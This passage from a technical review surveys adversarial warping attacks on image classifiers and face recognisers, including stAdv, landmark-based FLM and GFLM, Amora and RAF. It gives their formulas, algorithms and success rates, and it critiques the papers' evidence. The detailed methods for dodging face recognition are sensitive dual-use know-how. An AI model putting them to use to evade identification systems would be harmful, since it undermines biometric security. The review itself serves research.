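| 4 | 86.7% | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.5% | 1.17 | 5.5 |

The averages cover successful attacks only. A smoother field cannot move individual edges separately, so it has to move everything further. Some attacks counted as failures did fool the network but exceeded the three-pixel limit, which Alaifari and colleagues consider rather strict for smooth fields. Even so, the trend is a problem for an attacker who wants to warp a face gently, since broad, gradual changes are the most likely to look like natural variation.

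### One field for many images

stAdv and ADef start afresh for each image. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, looked for a single field that fools a network on most images. They trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a displacement field and, optionally, a noise pattern. In training, they applied its output to thousands of different photographs and adjusted the generator to make the target network wrong as often as possible. The finished field needs no further computation.

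They limited the warp with an explicit budget instead of a penalty. For each of the four directions (up, down, left and right), they took the root mean square of the differences between adjacent shifts:

$$\max_{j}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_p\lVert d(p)-d(q_j)\rVert^2}\leq 0.1$$

Here $q_j$ is the neighbour of $p$ in direction $j$ and $n$ is the number of pixels. They interpret the budget as a limit on every pair of neighbours, but it limits only an average. If the displacements differ by a whole pixel in 1% of the pairs and match in the rest, the root mean square difference is still 0.1 pixels, so the field could contain small tears.

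The warp was most useful when added to noise. On ImageNet, universal noise of up to 0.04 per colour value (about 10/255) fooled GoogLeNet, the most resistant of four networks, on 90.6% of images. Noise of 0.03 with a warp fooled it on 94.4%, and noise of 0.04 with a warp fooled it on 97.8%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test faces. A universal field might work well on aligned faces, because the eyes and mouth are in nearly the same place in every crop and the field would always move the same features. But the attacker would have to apply the field to the aligned crop, or work out where each pixel of the crop came from in the original photograph.

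### Adding noise or shifting colour

Warps mainly change the edges in an image, while noise within a fixed budget can change every part by the same small amount. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) proved in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* that combining the two can produce images that neither can produce alone.

Combining pixel noise with small shifts can produce images that neither method can produce alone, provided the original has a flat spot and an edge, as almost any portrait does. For example, the noise budget might be 8/255 (0.031), with horizontal and vertical shifts limited to half a pixel. At a flat spot, where all the surrounding pixels differ from a given pixel by less than 0.031, no permitted shift can change that pixel's value by the full noise budget. At an edge, where an adjacent pixel differs by more than 0.063, a half-pixel shift towards it changes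 the value by more than the noise budget allows. Neither method alone can therefore produce an image with a full noise change at the flat spot and a half-pixel shift at the edge.

Noise alone already reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy, so Jordan and colleagues measured the benefit on a network that they had trained to resist both kinds of change:

| Noise limit | Shift limit (pixels) | Remaining accuracy | LPIPS distance |
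|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 24.3% | 0.0050 |
| 8/255 | None | 36.1% | 0.0028 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 0.0026 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 0.0041 |

In the third row, allowing shifts of up to 0.4 pixels made the noise attack much stronger and slightly reduced the perceptual distance. Part of the reduction may come from LPIPS's tolerance of small shifts, but SSIM also improved.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, combined stAdv's warp with a change of colour. The colour change applies one function to every pixel, so that all pixels of a certain red, for instance, become the same lighter red. This keeps outlines and shading intact and allows larger changes than noise does. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the warp alone already cut accuracy to 0.9%, and adding the colour change only lowered it to 0.8%. On a network hardened against noise, accuracy was 59.2% under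 the colour change, 26.6% under the warp and 17.5% under both.

Aydin and colleagues warp only an image's colour, which leaves outlines in place, so they dropped the smoothness penalty. After they removed images with little colour, about 15% of the collection, their attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of images, compared with 97.3% for stAdv. The success rate fell to 88.8% when they limited every shift to less than a pixel in each direction. The method cannot work on a black-and-white portrait, or on a system that converts photographs to greyscale.

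### Why dense fields are slow to compute

Dense fields are slow to compute, which Dabouei and colleagues attribute to the quantity that stAdv minimises. They describe it as highly non-convex, meaning its surface has many separate dips where an optimiser can get stuck. The number of shifts does not explain the slowness, since noise attacks involve even more values.

The formulas suggest two reasons why this optimisation is difficult. First, each shift's gradient depends only on the nearest pixels, while the penalty discourages any pixel from moving alone, so a useful movement requires whole groups of pixels to shift together. Second, L-BFGS works best on smooth surfaces, but the square root in the penalty creates a sharp corner where two neighbours move identically, and every pair starts there if the image is unwarped.

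Later researchers mostly replaced L-BFGS with Adam or a variant of it, which needs less computation per step and no search for the step length. Even so, Jordan and colleagues ran at least 100 steps per image, Laidlaw and Feizi 300, and Aydin and colleagues 1,000. ADef's four steps show that an attacker can find a dense field quickly by accepting the nearest wrong label and the first field that works.

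### How a dense field can distort a face

Along a row of pixels, the smoothness penalty in stAdv adds up the changes in the shift, regardless of how abruptly they occur. If the shift grows from 0 to 2 pixels over 40 pixels, the row has 40 differences of 0.05, which add up to 2. If it jumps from 0 to 2 between one pixel and the next, the row has a single difference of 2. The penalty is the same in both cases, which is a weakness for faces because the gradual change slightly widens a cheek, while the sudden one breaks the line of the jaw.

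The penalty also doesn't account for anatomy, so it doesn't keep an iris round, the two eyes level or the sides of the mouth symmetrical. Xiao and colleagues found that the shifts sometimes point in different directions along the same edge. This is hard to see on a bird's feathers, but it would make an eyelid wavy. Zhang and colleagues observed that straight lines visibly curve once their budget exceeds 0.1, so spectacle frames and door frames behind the person could also bend.

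Restricting the warp to part of the image helps avoid distorting the background. Liu and colleagues used a detector to find the main object and warped only that region, with a strict limit on the size of the field. Their attack still succeeded on 99.9% to 100% of images, and participants judged 89% of the results to be unmodified. In a portrait, however, the main object is the face, so this method would still distort it.

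### Dense warps in 2026

Work from 2026 mostly describes the displacement field with fewer numbers or makes it more plausible, and it targets systems other than face matchers. The work closest to faces is *AutoFFS* (2026), which uses an adversarial warp to plan facial feminisation surgery. It deforms a three-dimensional scan until a group of classifiers assigns it to the target class, concentrating on whichever classifier is furthest from doing so. The attack moves a grid of control points and interpolates the rest of the field from them. A bending-energy penalty, which squares the changes in slope, keeps the field smooth. In the cheek and jaw example, such a penalty would be 0.005 for the gradual change and 8 for the jump. To keep the two sides of the face alike, the method also runs the classifiers on a mirror image of the scan.

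*SRAW-Attack* (2026), which attacks networks that recognise targets in radar images, also replaces the free field with control points. It extends their shifts to the whole image with a thin-plate spline, a formula that interpolates smoothly between the points. To speed up the attack, *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) trains a network to predict a harmful field directly instead of optimising one for each image. It uses the results as training data for a system that outlines objects.

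The original stAdv formula is also still used. *ARMOR* (2026) includes it among several attacks on classifiers that label images as real or fake. It selects the attack or blend of attacks with the best combined score for confidence and SSIM. Because small displacements lower SSIM so much, this rule probably favours the other attacks over stAdv.

Bending an image can also hinder an attacker. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) computes noise on randomly altered copies of an image so that the noise also fools other networks. Changes of perspective, which keep straight lines straight, gave an average success rate of 80.7%. Thin-plate splines with nine control points stayed below 75% at every strength tested, which the paper attributes to unreliable gradients from the distorted shapes.

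## Attacks that move facial landmarks

Dabouei and colleagues designed two attacks that change the proportions of a face by choosing shifts for only the 68 landmarks that a common detector finds, rather than for every pixel. A formula computes the rest of the warp. Fast landmark manipulation (FLM) moves each landmark independently, so the attacker chooses 136 numbers whatever the size of the photograph. The grouped version, GFLM, moves and resizes whole features, such as the nose, so the attacker chooses at most 20 numbers.

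Both attacks target what Dabouei and colleagues call "passive" face recognition, in which people submit a photograph for a system to keep on file. The operator has unlimited time to examine the photograph, whereas a surveillance system has to decide quickly. But an attacker whose warped photograph passes that examination may escape recognition for as long as it stays on file. Both attacks are white-box, so they use the network's gradients, and both are dodging attacks, so any wrong identity counts as success.

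### How 68 shifts warp a whole image

The detector, from the open-source library Dlib, places 17 landmarks along the jaw, 11 across each eye and its eyebrow, 9 on the nose and 20 on the mouth. It runs once, on the original photograph, and the attack then moves landmark $i$ from $(u_i,v_i)$ to $(u_i+\Delta u_i,\,v_i+\Delta v_i)$. These shifts point from the old position to the new one, which is the opposite of the convention for dense fields.

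A thin-plate spline extends the landmark shifts to the rest of the image. *Principal Warps* (Bookstein, 1989) uses such splines to compare biological shapes and explains them by analogy with a thin steel sheet. If clamps hold the sheet at different heights at a few points, it settles into the shape that needs the least bending energy. To get a warp, Bookstein uses two sheets. The height of one at each point gives the horizontal shift there, and the height of the other gives the vertical shift.

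The new horizontal position of a point $(u,v)$ is

$$h(u,v)=a_1+a_2u+a_3v+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,U(r_i),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r^2$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from $(u,v)$ to landmark $i$. The first three terms stretch, slant or shift the whole image evenly, which takes no bending energy. Each of the other terms bends the image around one landmark, with a strength of $w_i$. For 68 landmarks, this makes 71 unknowns. Each landmark has to arrive exactly at its new position, which gives 68 equations. The other three make the weights sum to zero, both on their own and after multiplication by the landmarks' horizontal or vertical positions. All 71 equations are linear, so a computer can solve them directly, without a search.

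Bookstein gives an example with four landmarks at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle of radius 1. The top and bottom landmarks move down by 0.25, and the left and right landmarks move up by 0.25. The solution has weights of −0.0902 for the top and bottom landmarks and +0.0902 for the left and right ones. The centre of the circle does not move, because it is at distance 1 from every landmark and the logarithm of 1 is zero. A point halfway between the centre and the top landmark moves down by 0.083, a third as far as the landmark.

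Far above the top landmark, the downward shift grows towards 0.36, so distant points move further than the landmark. In portraits, this affects the forehead and hair, which contain none of the 68 landmarks. Dabouei and colleagues give their spline $2(k+3)$ parameters for $k$ landmarks, which allows no extra points to hold the corners of the photograph still. The hairline and background therefore move as a side effect.

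A spline can also fold the image over itself. Bookstein points out that folds do not arise with realistic biological data, but an attacker's shifts need not be realistic. When a mouth is closed, the landmarks on the inner edges of the two lips almost coincide. If the upper one moves down a pixel and the lower one up a pixel, they can swap places and turn the strip between them upside down.

The simplest way to draw the warped image is to fit the spline in reverse, from the moved landmarks to the original ones, and read the pixel values by bilinear interpolation.

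### FLM step by step

FLM looks for the landmark shifts that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$L=-\log p_c-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\Delta u_i^2+\Delta v_i^2\big)$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right person. The first term is the classification loss, which rises as that probability falls. The second penalises the mean squared displacement of the landmarks. Dabouei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100 and measure positions on a scale from −1 to 1 across the image.

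In each round, FLM warps the photograph, runs the network and computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to every landmark coordinate. It then moves each coordinate by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases $L$:

$$\Delta u_i\leftarrow\Delta u_i+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\Delta u_i}\Big)$$

The vertical shifts follow the same rule, which is the FGSM step applied to landmark positions instead of pixel values. FLM repeats this step until the network misidentifies the face.

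In FLM, unlike in stAdv, the gradient for each landmark combines the effects of all the pixels that move with it, and the spline makes neighbouring pixels move together from the start. This is probably the main reason FLM needs so few steps.

The displacement penalty has no effect on the first step because no landmark has moved yet, so all 136 coordinates move by $\varepsilon$, however little they matter. After that, the penalty can reverse the direction of a step but not shorten it, because the update uses only the sign of the gradient. The direction reverses when the penalty's slope is steeper than that of the classification loss.

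With the published settings and a 112-pixel crop, a landmark one pixel from its original position moves back only if moving another pixel away would raise the classification loss by less than about 0.001. For example, if that extra pixel would lower the right person's logit by 0.5 relative to everyone else's, and the network assigns the right person a probability of 90%, the loss rises by about 0.06 and the landmark moves farther away. At a probability of 99.9%, the loss rises by only about 0.0006, so the landmark moves back. The penalty therefore mainly limits FLM on photographs that the network recognises with very high confidence.

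FLM can also pull neighbouring landmarks in opposite directions. Dabouei and colleagues say in their introduction that the warped faces lie entirely within the range of natural images, but they later acknowledge that several updates can "severely distort" a face. *RAF* (Kasichainula, Mansourifar and Shi, 2022), a later paper on face warping, lists low image quality as FLM's main limitation.

### GFLM and the closed-form fit

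GFLM shifts each landmark as FLM does, then replaces the individual shifts with the closest match that moves each group of landmarks as a whole. The five groups are the jaw, each eye with its eyebrow, the nose and the mouth. A group can move and change its width and height, but it cannot rotate, because a tilted nose or mouth would look unnatural.

Take the horizontal positions $p_1,\dots,p_n$ of the landmarks in one group, with mean $\bar p$ and individual shifts $d_1,\dots,d_n$. GFLM gives each landmark the new position $\alpha(p_j-\bar p)+\beta$, with the scale $\alpha$ and the centre $\beta$ that come closest, in the least-squares sense, to the positions $p_j+d_j$. The solution is

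$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)(p_j+d_j)}{\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)^2},\qquad \beta=\bar p+\frac{1}{n}\sum_j d_j$$

This is the same calculation as fitting a straight line to the new horizontal positions plotted against the old ones. A separate fit handles the vertical positions.

For example, suppose a group has three landmarks at horizontal positions 10, 20 and 30, and the gradient steps have shifted them by +3, 0 and −1, to 13, 20 and 29. The mean of the original positions is 20, so the distances from it are −10, 0 and 10. The scale is

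$$\alpha=\frac{(-10)(13)+(0)(20)+(10)(29)}{100+0+100}=\frac{160}{200}=0.8$$

The average shift is two-thirds of a pixel to the right, so the centre moves to 20.67. The new positions are 12.67, 20.67 and 28.67. The group is now 20% narrower, and the three landmarks are still evenly spaced.

GFLM discards any part of the shifts that doesn't move or resize the group as a whole. If the three shifts are +1, −2 and +1, the formulas give a scale of 1 and a centre of 20, so no landmark moves. This prevents a jagged nose or a wavy lip, but it also removes part of each gradient step, so GFLM usually needs more steps than FLM.

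Taking the sign first also discards how strongly each landmark affects the score, so a feature moves in the direction that most of its landmarks step. If six of the nose's nine landmarks step right and three step left, the nose moves right by a third of $\varepsilon$, even if the three have a much greater effect on the score. An attacker who directly computed the score's gradient with respect to the scale and centre would avoid this problem.

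To keep faces looking natural, Dabouei and colleagues also required the two eyes to have the same scale and vertical position, which reduces the 20 adjustable numbers to 17. They set $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the displacement penalty, because they considered the grouping enough to keep the face similar to the original.

### Success on an undefended network

The target was an open-source version of FaceNet that Dabouei and colleagues trained as a classifier on the more than 494,000 photographs in CASIA-WebFace. They attacked photographs from the same collection and ran stAdv for comparison:

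| Attack | Success rate | Average steps | Average time per photograph | Average probability left for the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLM | 99.86% | 2.8 | 0.126 s | 0.7% |
| GFLM | 99.96% | 5.2 | 0.254 s | 1.2% |
| stAdv | 99.18% | not reported | 27.2 s | 1.7% |

All three attacks almost always work, so the main difference is speed. FLM is about 215 times as fast as stAdv, and GFLM about 107 times. One step of either landmark attack takes roughly 0.05 seconds, so FLM could take more than 500 steps in the time stAdv needs for one photograph.

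Twenty-seven seconds would also be fast enough for someone submitting a single altered photograph. Speed is more useful for making altered faces in bulk. *Robust Facial Landmark Detection via Aggregation on Geometrically Manipulated Faces* (2020) adapts the landmark attack to produce several versions of each face, all of which the recogniser misidentifies, and uses them to make landmark detection more reliable.

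The success rates come from a closed-set test, so they are weak evidence about a matcher that uses a threshold. The paper also doesn't mention holding back any photographs from training. However, in the one example that Deb and colleagues show, a GFLM face failed to match on ArcFace, scoring 0.33, below the threshold of 0.36.

GFLM also had no displacement limit, so it could keep shrinking a nose or moving a mouth until the network failed. A large enough change would defeat any recogniser. The average of 5.2 steps suggests that most faces did not need extreme changes. However, Dabouei and colleagues report neither the step size $\varepsilon$ nor the average displacement, so readers cannot convert the steps into pixels.

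The missing limit also makes it hard to tell what grouping contributes. Unlike FLM, GFLM groups the landmarks and has no penalty. Either change could explain why it succeeds slightly more often here and does better on adversarially trained versions of the network. Running FLM without a penalty, or GFLM with one, would separate the two effects, but the paper includes neither test.

### Which features matter most

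Dabouei and colleagues also restricted each attack to one part of the face at a time. For this test, they separated the eyes from the eyebrows:

| Part of the face | FLM success | FLM average steps | GFLM success | GFLM average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 82.5% | 8.8 | 89.4% | 10.7 |
| Eyebrows | 61.9% | 9.6 | 79.5% | 21.1 |
| Eyes | 55.6% | 11.5 | 83.1% | 18.6 |
| Mouth | 49.3% | 10.4 | 77.1% | 20.2 |
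| Jaw | 12.5% | 8.7 | 49.3% | 37.6 |
| All | 99.9% | 2.8 | 100.0% | 5.2 |

The nose is the most effective single target and the jaw by far the least, even though the nose has 9 landmarks and the jaw has 17. Mouths, eyes and eyebrows move with expression, and the jaw's outline changes with weight, beards and camera angle. A network that has seen many photographs of each person may have learned to tolerate these changes but not a displaced nose. The nose is also small, so a shift of a few pixels changes its proportions more than the jaw's.

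The gap between the two attacks is widest for the jaw, where GFLM succeeded about four times as often as FLM. The penalty in FLM may explain this. Moving the jaw lowers the correct person's score slowly, so on photographs that the network recognises confidently, the penalty can turn the landmarks back before they have much effect. GFLM has no penalty and keeps moving them as long as the gradient is nonzero. But if the jaw and whole-face attacks used the same step size, the jaw attack's average of 37.6 steps would let landmarks move more than seven times as far as in the whole-face attack.

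The nose stands out less clearly in other research. In *What makes you, you?*, Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022) swapped individual features between faces and found that the eyes and eyebrows mattered most to recognition networks. The two results are compatible because a swap replaces a feature's shape, colour and texture, whereas a landmark attack keeps the person's own feature and moves it slightly.

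Kasichainula and colleagues applied ready-made warps, also based on 68 landmarks, and concluded that stretching the nose was the best way to dodge recognition. Their counts support this for only one of the four systems they tested in detail, Amazon's Rekognition service. On Rekognition, stretching the nose produced 399 successful dodges across three collections of photographs, while adding a smile produced 104 and raising the eyebrows 54. On the three research networks combined, raising the eyebrows produced the most dodges (335), followed by adding a smile (283) and stretching the nose (281). The most effective feature therefore seems to depend on the network and the type of warp.

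### Varying eight features of the face

To justify the use of gradients, Dabouei and colleagues tested how the network responds to gradual changes in a face's geometry. They defined eight measurements. Four are the horizontal distance between the eyes (together with their eyebrows), the vertical position of the eyes and eyebrows, and the horizontal positions of the nose and mouth. The other four are the sizes of the jaw, mouth, nose and eyes. They varied one measurement at a time on CASIA-WebFace faces that the network classified correctly, and averaged the probability it gave the correct person over all identities.

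For all eight measurements, the average probability was highest near the face's real geometry and fell as the measurement moved away from it in either direction. Dabouei and colleagues concluded that facial geometry is highly discriminative and that recognition networks identify people by the relative geometry of their faces.

The network's score peaks at the original geometry, but this is weaker evidence that geometry has a special role than it seems. The experiment included only faces that the network got right before any change, which favours such a peak. The network had also probably trained on many of the same photographs, so almost any alteration might lower the score. A comparison with changes that leave the geometry alone, such as slight blurring, would help to test whether geometry is special.

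Moving a landmark also moves the edges and skin texture around it, so the attack could fool a network that doesn't measure distances between features. Early face recognition systems did measure these distances. *Face Recognition* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a comparison in which matching images of brightness gradients was more accurate than matching landmark geometry. In an early version of their landmark attack paper, Dabouei and colleagues called landmark positions "the most discriminative information" for identifying a person, but they changed this to "highly discriminative information" in the conclusion of the published version.

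### Whether the score changes in a straight line

From the same experiment, Dabouei and colleagues concluded that the network's predictions are "highly linear" around the original landmark positions, which they say is why gradient steps work. The idea comes from research on noise attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM, hypothesised that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". A noise attack changes tens of thousands of pixel values by a tiny amount each, so a straight-line approximation has to hold only over a very short distance. A landmark attack has just 136 numbers to change and must change each one by more, so the approximation has to hold over a longer distance.

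Taken literally, the claim conflicts with a smooth peak, where the slope at the top is zero and a linear approximation therefore predicts no change in any direction. If every landmark were exactly at its peak, the gradient would be zero and FLM could not take its first step. The claim makes sense only if it refers to the slopes on either side of the peak.

The averaged curves don't show whether each person's curve is a straight slope. For example, a network might recognise each of four people with 100% probability until their mouth is widened past some limit, and with 0% probability after that. If the limits are just under 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the average probability is 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% once the mouths are widened by those full percentages. These averages lie on a straight line, even though each person's probability drops suddenly.

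FLM does not need the score to change linearly as a landmark moves. Suppose the score is highest when a landmark is half a pixel to the right of its current position, and falls by 0.02 times the square of the distance from that point. The gradient correctly sends the landmark to the left. Over the first three pixels, a linear estimate predicts a fall of 0.06, but the actual fall is 0.24. The estimate is wrong by a factor of four, but FLM uses only the direction, which is correct throughout the move.

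The step counts in the region test are better evidence on linearity than the curves. If shifting each of the five parts of the face lowers the correct person's lead at a steady rate, and these effects add up, the rates from the single-region attacks imply that FLM needs 1.9 steps on the whole face and GFLM needs 3.7. If the lead instead falls with the square of the shift, the predictions are 4.3 and 7.7. The actual averages, 2.8 and 5.2, lie in between. This calculation is rough because it treats averages over many photographs as if they described a single face. If the averages leave out failed attacks, they make the single-region attacks look more effective than they are. Both sets of predictions would then be too low, and the real response would be closer to linear than this comparison suggests.

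Gradient methods have done less well with other warps. Engstrom and colleagues rotated whole photographs of everyday objects by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of the image size, then compared three ways to find combinations that a network would misclassify. On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced a network's accuracy from 76% to 63%. Picking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 48%, and trying every combination on a grid reduced it to 31%. The gradient method got stuck on the many small peaks in the loss. But these attacks made large movements by adjusting only three numbers. FLM makes small movements by adjusting 136, so it has many more ways to avoid getting stuck.

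*SRAW-Attack* is closer in design, since it optimises the positions of nine spline control points on radar images. To reduce noise in the gradient, it averages the gradients from several warped copies of the image and combines the result with those from earlier steps. Even so, its average success rate with full access to the network was 78.6%, well below FLM's on faces. The networks and images are too different for a direct comparison, but FLM's success after two or three plain gradient steps may not carry over to every spline warp.

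## Warping attacks without access to the model

stAdv, ADef, FLM and GFLM all need the network's gradients. Without them, an attacker can compute a warp such as GFLM on a substitute network and rely on transfer. Other attacks learn from warps that worked before, try a few ready-made ones, or estimate the gradient from the scores that the system returns.

### How Amora learns a warp from smiles

In *Amora*, Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019) predict a displacement field directly from the face. They started with front-facing or nearly front-facing photographs of 182 celebrities and used StyleGAN, an image generator, to make each one smile a little more from image to image, producing 18,200 images in all. They ran these through the network under attack and kept the ones that fooled it. Another network, FlowNet2, estimated the optical flow, which is how far each part of the face had moved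 between images. Each success gave them a face and a displacement field that had worked on it.

To connect faces with fields, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many long lists of numbers as mixtures of a few common patterns. Each list contained the brightness of every pixel in one face, followed by the horizontal and vertical shifts of the field. Every pattern that PCA finds therefore has an image part and a field part. Let the columns of $W_x$ be the image parts of the strongest patterns and the columns of $W_f$ their field parts. For a new face $y$, the predicted field $d$ is

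$$\alpha=(W_x^\top W_x)^{-1}W_x^\top y,\qquad d=W_f\,\alpha$$

The first formula finds the mixture $\alpha$ of image parts that comes closest to the new face, and the second applies the same mixture to the field parts.

For example, a single pattern might have an image part of (0.36, 0.48) at two pixels and a field part that shifts the corner of the mouth by 0.8 pixels. If a new face differs from the average face by 0.18 and 0.24 at those two pixels, which is half the image part, the pattern's weight in the mixture is 0.5 and the corner of the mouth moves by 0.4 pixels. Predicting the field takes no queries, although collecting the examples took thousands.

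PCA works with differences from the average field, and the published formula does not add that average back. Taken literally, the formula would leave out the part of the smile that all the faces share.

A bigger weakness is that the method learns only from successes, so it has no way to distinguish a smile that fools the network from one that does not. The definition of success was also loose, since it included any image that the network identified with less than 60% confidence. By this definition, there were 9,621 successes on one network and 10,536 on the other, more than half the number of generated images. The predicted fields may therefore be ordinary smiles, with little that is specific to fooling a network. Some successes may not be due to the smile, because StyleGAN redraws the whole face and can alter other details.

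### Success at different strengths

The two target networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, were closed-set classifiers for 2,000 and 1,000 celebrities. Wang and colleagues scaled each predicted field up or down to a chosen strength, measured as the L2 norm of all its shifts. They also ran an open-set test on versions of the networks trained with 500 people. The last column gives the share of same-person pairs that the open-set ResNet50 accepted at a FAR of 0.1%:

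| Strength of the warp | VGG16 fooled | ResNet50 fooled | Pairs accepted, open-set ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warp | not reported | not reported | 93.4% |
| 2 | 34% | 2% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 34% | 1% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 8% | 92.9% |
| 200 | 52% | 16% | 90.4% |
| 300 | 59% | 23% | 85.2% |
| 400 | 61% | 37% | 79.0% |
| 500 | 61% | 50% | 71.7% |
| 600 | 61% | 60% | 64.5% |

The warp probably causes almost none of the 34% rate at the top of the VGG16 column. The rate is the same at a strength of 2 as at 10, even though every shift is five times as large at 10. It was also 34% when Wang and colleagues limited the largest shift to 0.1 of a pixel. An attack that uses gradients might succeed with shifts that small, but a generic smile is unlikely to. More likely, VGG16 misidentifies about a third of these photographs even without the warp, or identifies them with too little confidence if the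 60% rule also applied here. Running the unwarped photographs through the network would show whether this is the case, but the closed-set results don't include that test.

Wang and colleagues conclude that VGG16 is much more vulnerable than ResNet50. But if the 34% is ordinary error, the warp at its highest strength makes VGG16 fail on about 41% of the faces it would otherwise recognise, compared with 59% for ResNet50. VGG16 is still more affected at strengths up to 400.

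The VGG16 figures also seem to come from very few photographs. The paper lists 1,141 test images for this network, but the ten success rates it gives to three decimal places (0.295, 0.341, 0.386 and so on) are all within 0.001 of a multiple of 1/44. If the test set had 44 images, the rise from 34% to 61% represents 12 images. The same calculation suggests about 208 images for ResNet50.

The stronger warps go far beyond a natural smile. At the strength PCA predicts, without scaling, the field fooled ResNet50 on only 4.3% of images, about the rate Wang and colleagues measured with a largest shift of one pixel. Largest shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels gave rates of 8%, 18% and 23%, close to those at L2 strengths of 100, 200 and 300. A strength of 600 therefore probably moves some part of the face by about 12 pixels, so the 60% success rate needs a warp roughly ten times as strong as the one PCA predicts.

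### Faces the network has never seen

In the open-set test, the strongest warp made ResNet50 reject an extra 29% of same-person pairs, about half its effect on the closed-set version. Acceptance by the open-set VGG16 fell less, from 94.7% to 82.7%. The weakest warp had almost no effect on ResNet50 (93.38% before and 93.37% after), which is another reason to doubt that equally weak warps caused the closed-set failures.

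Moderate warps slightly lowered ResNet50's equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. It fell from 1.52% without a warp to 1.31% at a strength of 100, but rose to 4.2% at 600. These measures come from a separate curve for each strength, each with its own threshold. A deployed matcher keeps one threshold, so its rejection rate could differ. The matchers were also trained on 500 people, which makes them weak by current standards.

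### Transfer and random warps

Wang and colleagues report that warps transferred between VGG16 and ResNet50 in 92.6% and 93.5% of cases when they set the strength by L2 norm, and in 88.5% and 89.3% when they set it by the largest shift. These figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. At a strength of 200, the attack fooled VGG16 on 52% of images. If about 90% of those warps also fooled ResNet50, they would fool it on around 47% of images, but the attack designed for ResNet50 fooled it on only 16%. The transfer test may have used only the strongest warps or a looser definition of success. Until someone repeats the test, the other results are a better guide to how well these warps work on an unfamiliar network.

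To check whether the shape of the smile matters, Wang and colleagues attacked VGG16 with random fields that gave every pixel its own shift. They grouped the successes by how similar the warped image was to the original, using SSIM and then a cosine similarity. In the most similar group, the success rates were:

| Source of the shifts | SSIM of at least 0.95 | Cosine similarity of at least 0.998 |
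|---|---|---|
| Amora | 37.3% | 42.0% |
| Uniform, between −2 and 1 | 4.6% | 22.2% |
| Uniform, between −1 and 1 | 3.5% | 44.4% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.2% | 31.2% |

When the change is subtle, Amora beats all three random fields on SSIM, but one of the fields does slightly better on cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that Amora beats all three therefore doesn't hold on both measures.

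The SSIM comparison also favours Amora for a reason unrelated to smiles. Amora's success rates across the similarity groups add up to 49%, its average success over all strengths, so each rate appears to be a share of all attempts rather than of the attempts in that group. Random fields scramble fine detail, so few of their images reach an SSIM of 0.95, and their share in that group is low however well they fool the network. Amora's share also includes the many photographs that VGG16 probably gets wrong without any warp.

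Another control kept Amora's own shifts but shuffled them among the pixels or between the horizontal and vertical directions. It has the same problem, because shuffling destroys the smoothness of the field. A fairer test would apply one person's smile to another person's face at the same strength. The field would stay smooth, and only its match to the face would be lost.

### Trying ready-made warps

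The RAF attack by Kasichainula and colleagues involves no learning. It uses preset warps, such as a smile, raised eyebrows or a stretched nose, that each alter one region of the face. It submits warped photographs until the system returns a different answer or the attack runs out of queries, and it can apply one preset on top of another. In the main test, it was allowed three queries per face. Most successful dodges took one query on the researchers' own collection of photographs and two on the CelebA and CASIA-WebFace collections. So few queries would not trigger a limit of 50 failed attempts.

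The paper calls this recursive optimisation and borrows a proof that such a search takes exponentially less time than an ordinary one. The proof has little bearing on the results, because the search has only three presets to choose from. The attack needs few queries because an ordinary change of expression is often enough to cause an error.

It is difficult to say how often that happens, because the results give the number of successes but not the number of attempts. Only the researchers' own collection has a stated size, 101 celebrity faces. On that collection, stretching the nose produced 68 dodges against Rekognition, so at most 67% of the faces escaped recognition. The true share is lower if some faces contributed more than one warped image. The results table also leaves out unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show how many of the celebrities Rekognition would have missed without any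 warping.

Some of the Rekognition counts look wrong. Kasichainula and colleagues define a dodge as an image for which the system returns no identity, and impersonation as one for which it returns the wrong identity, so one image can't be both. But five of the nine impersonation counts match the dodging counts for the same warp and collection. For smiles, both are 47 on CelebA and 24 on CASIA-WebFace. Either the table contains copying errors or the researchers counted the same images twice. Their impersonation is also easier than the usual kind, since any wrong identity counts.

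For the three research networks, the definition of success changes from one test to the next:

| Network and photographs | Confidence that counts as a dodge | Confidence that counts as impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| All three, own collection | 50% to 94.99% | above 95% |
| VGG16 and SENet50, CelebA | 50% to 94.99% | above 95% |
| ResNet50, CelebA | below 1% | above 70% |
| VGG16 and SENet50, CASIA-WebFace | 80% to 97.9% | above 98% |
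| ResNet50, CASIA-WebFace | 50% to 94.99% | above 95% |

The confidence is presumably the network's score for the name it returns. A wrong name at 90% would then count as a dodge for VGG16 on CelebA but as impersonation for ResNet50 on the same photographs. At 60%, it would count as a dodge for VGG16 on CelebA but not as a success on CASIA-WebFace. Kasichainula and colleagues give no reason for these thresholds, and the counts can't be compared across networks or collections.

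The strength of the preset matters too. Across four example faces with eight warps each, 20 of the 32 images fooled the system. The weakest smile failed on all four faces, and the two stronger smiles succeeded on all four. The paper's section on the comparison with GFLM and Amora contains no figures.

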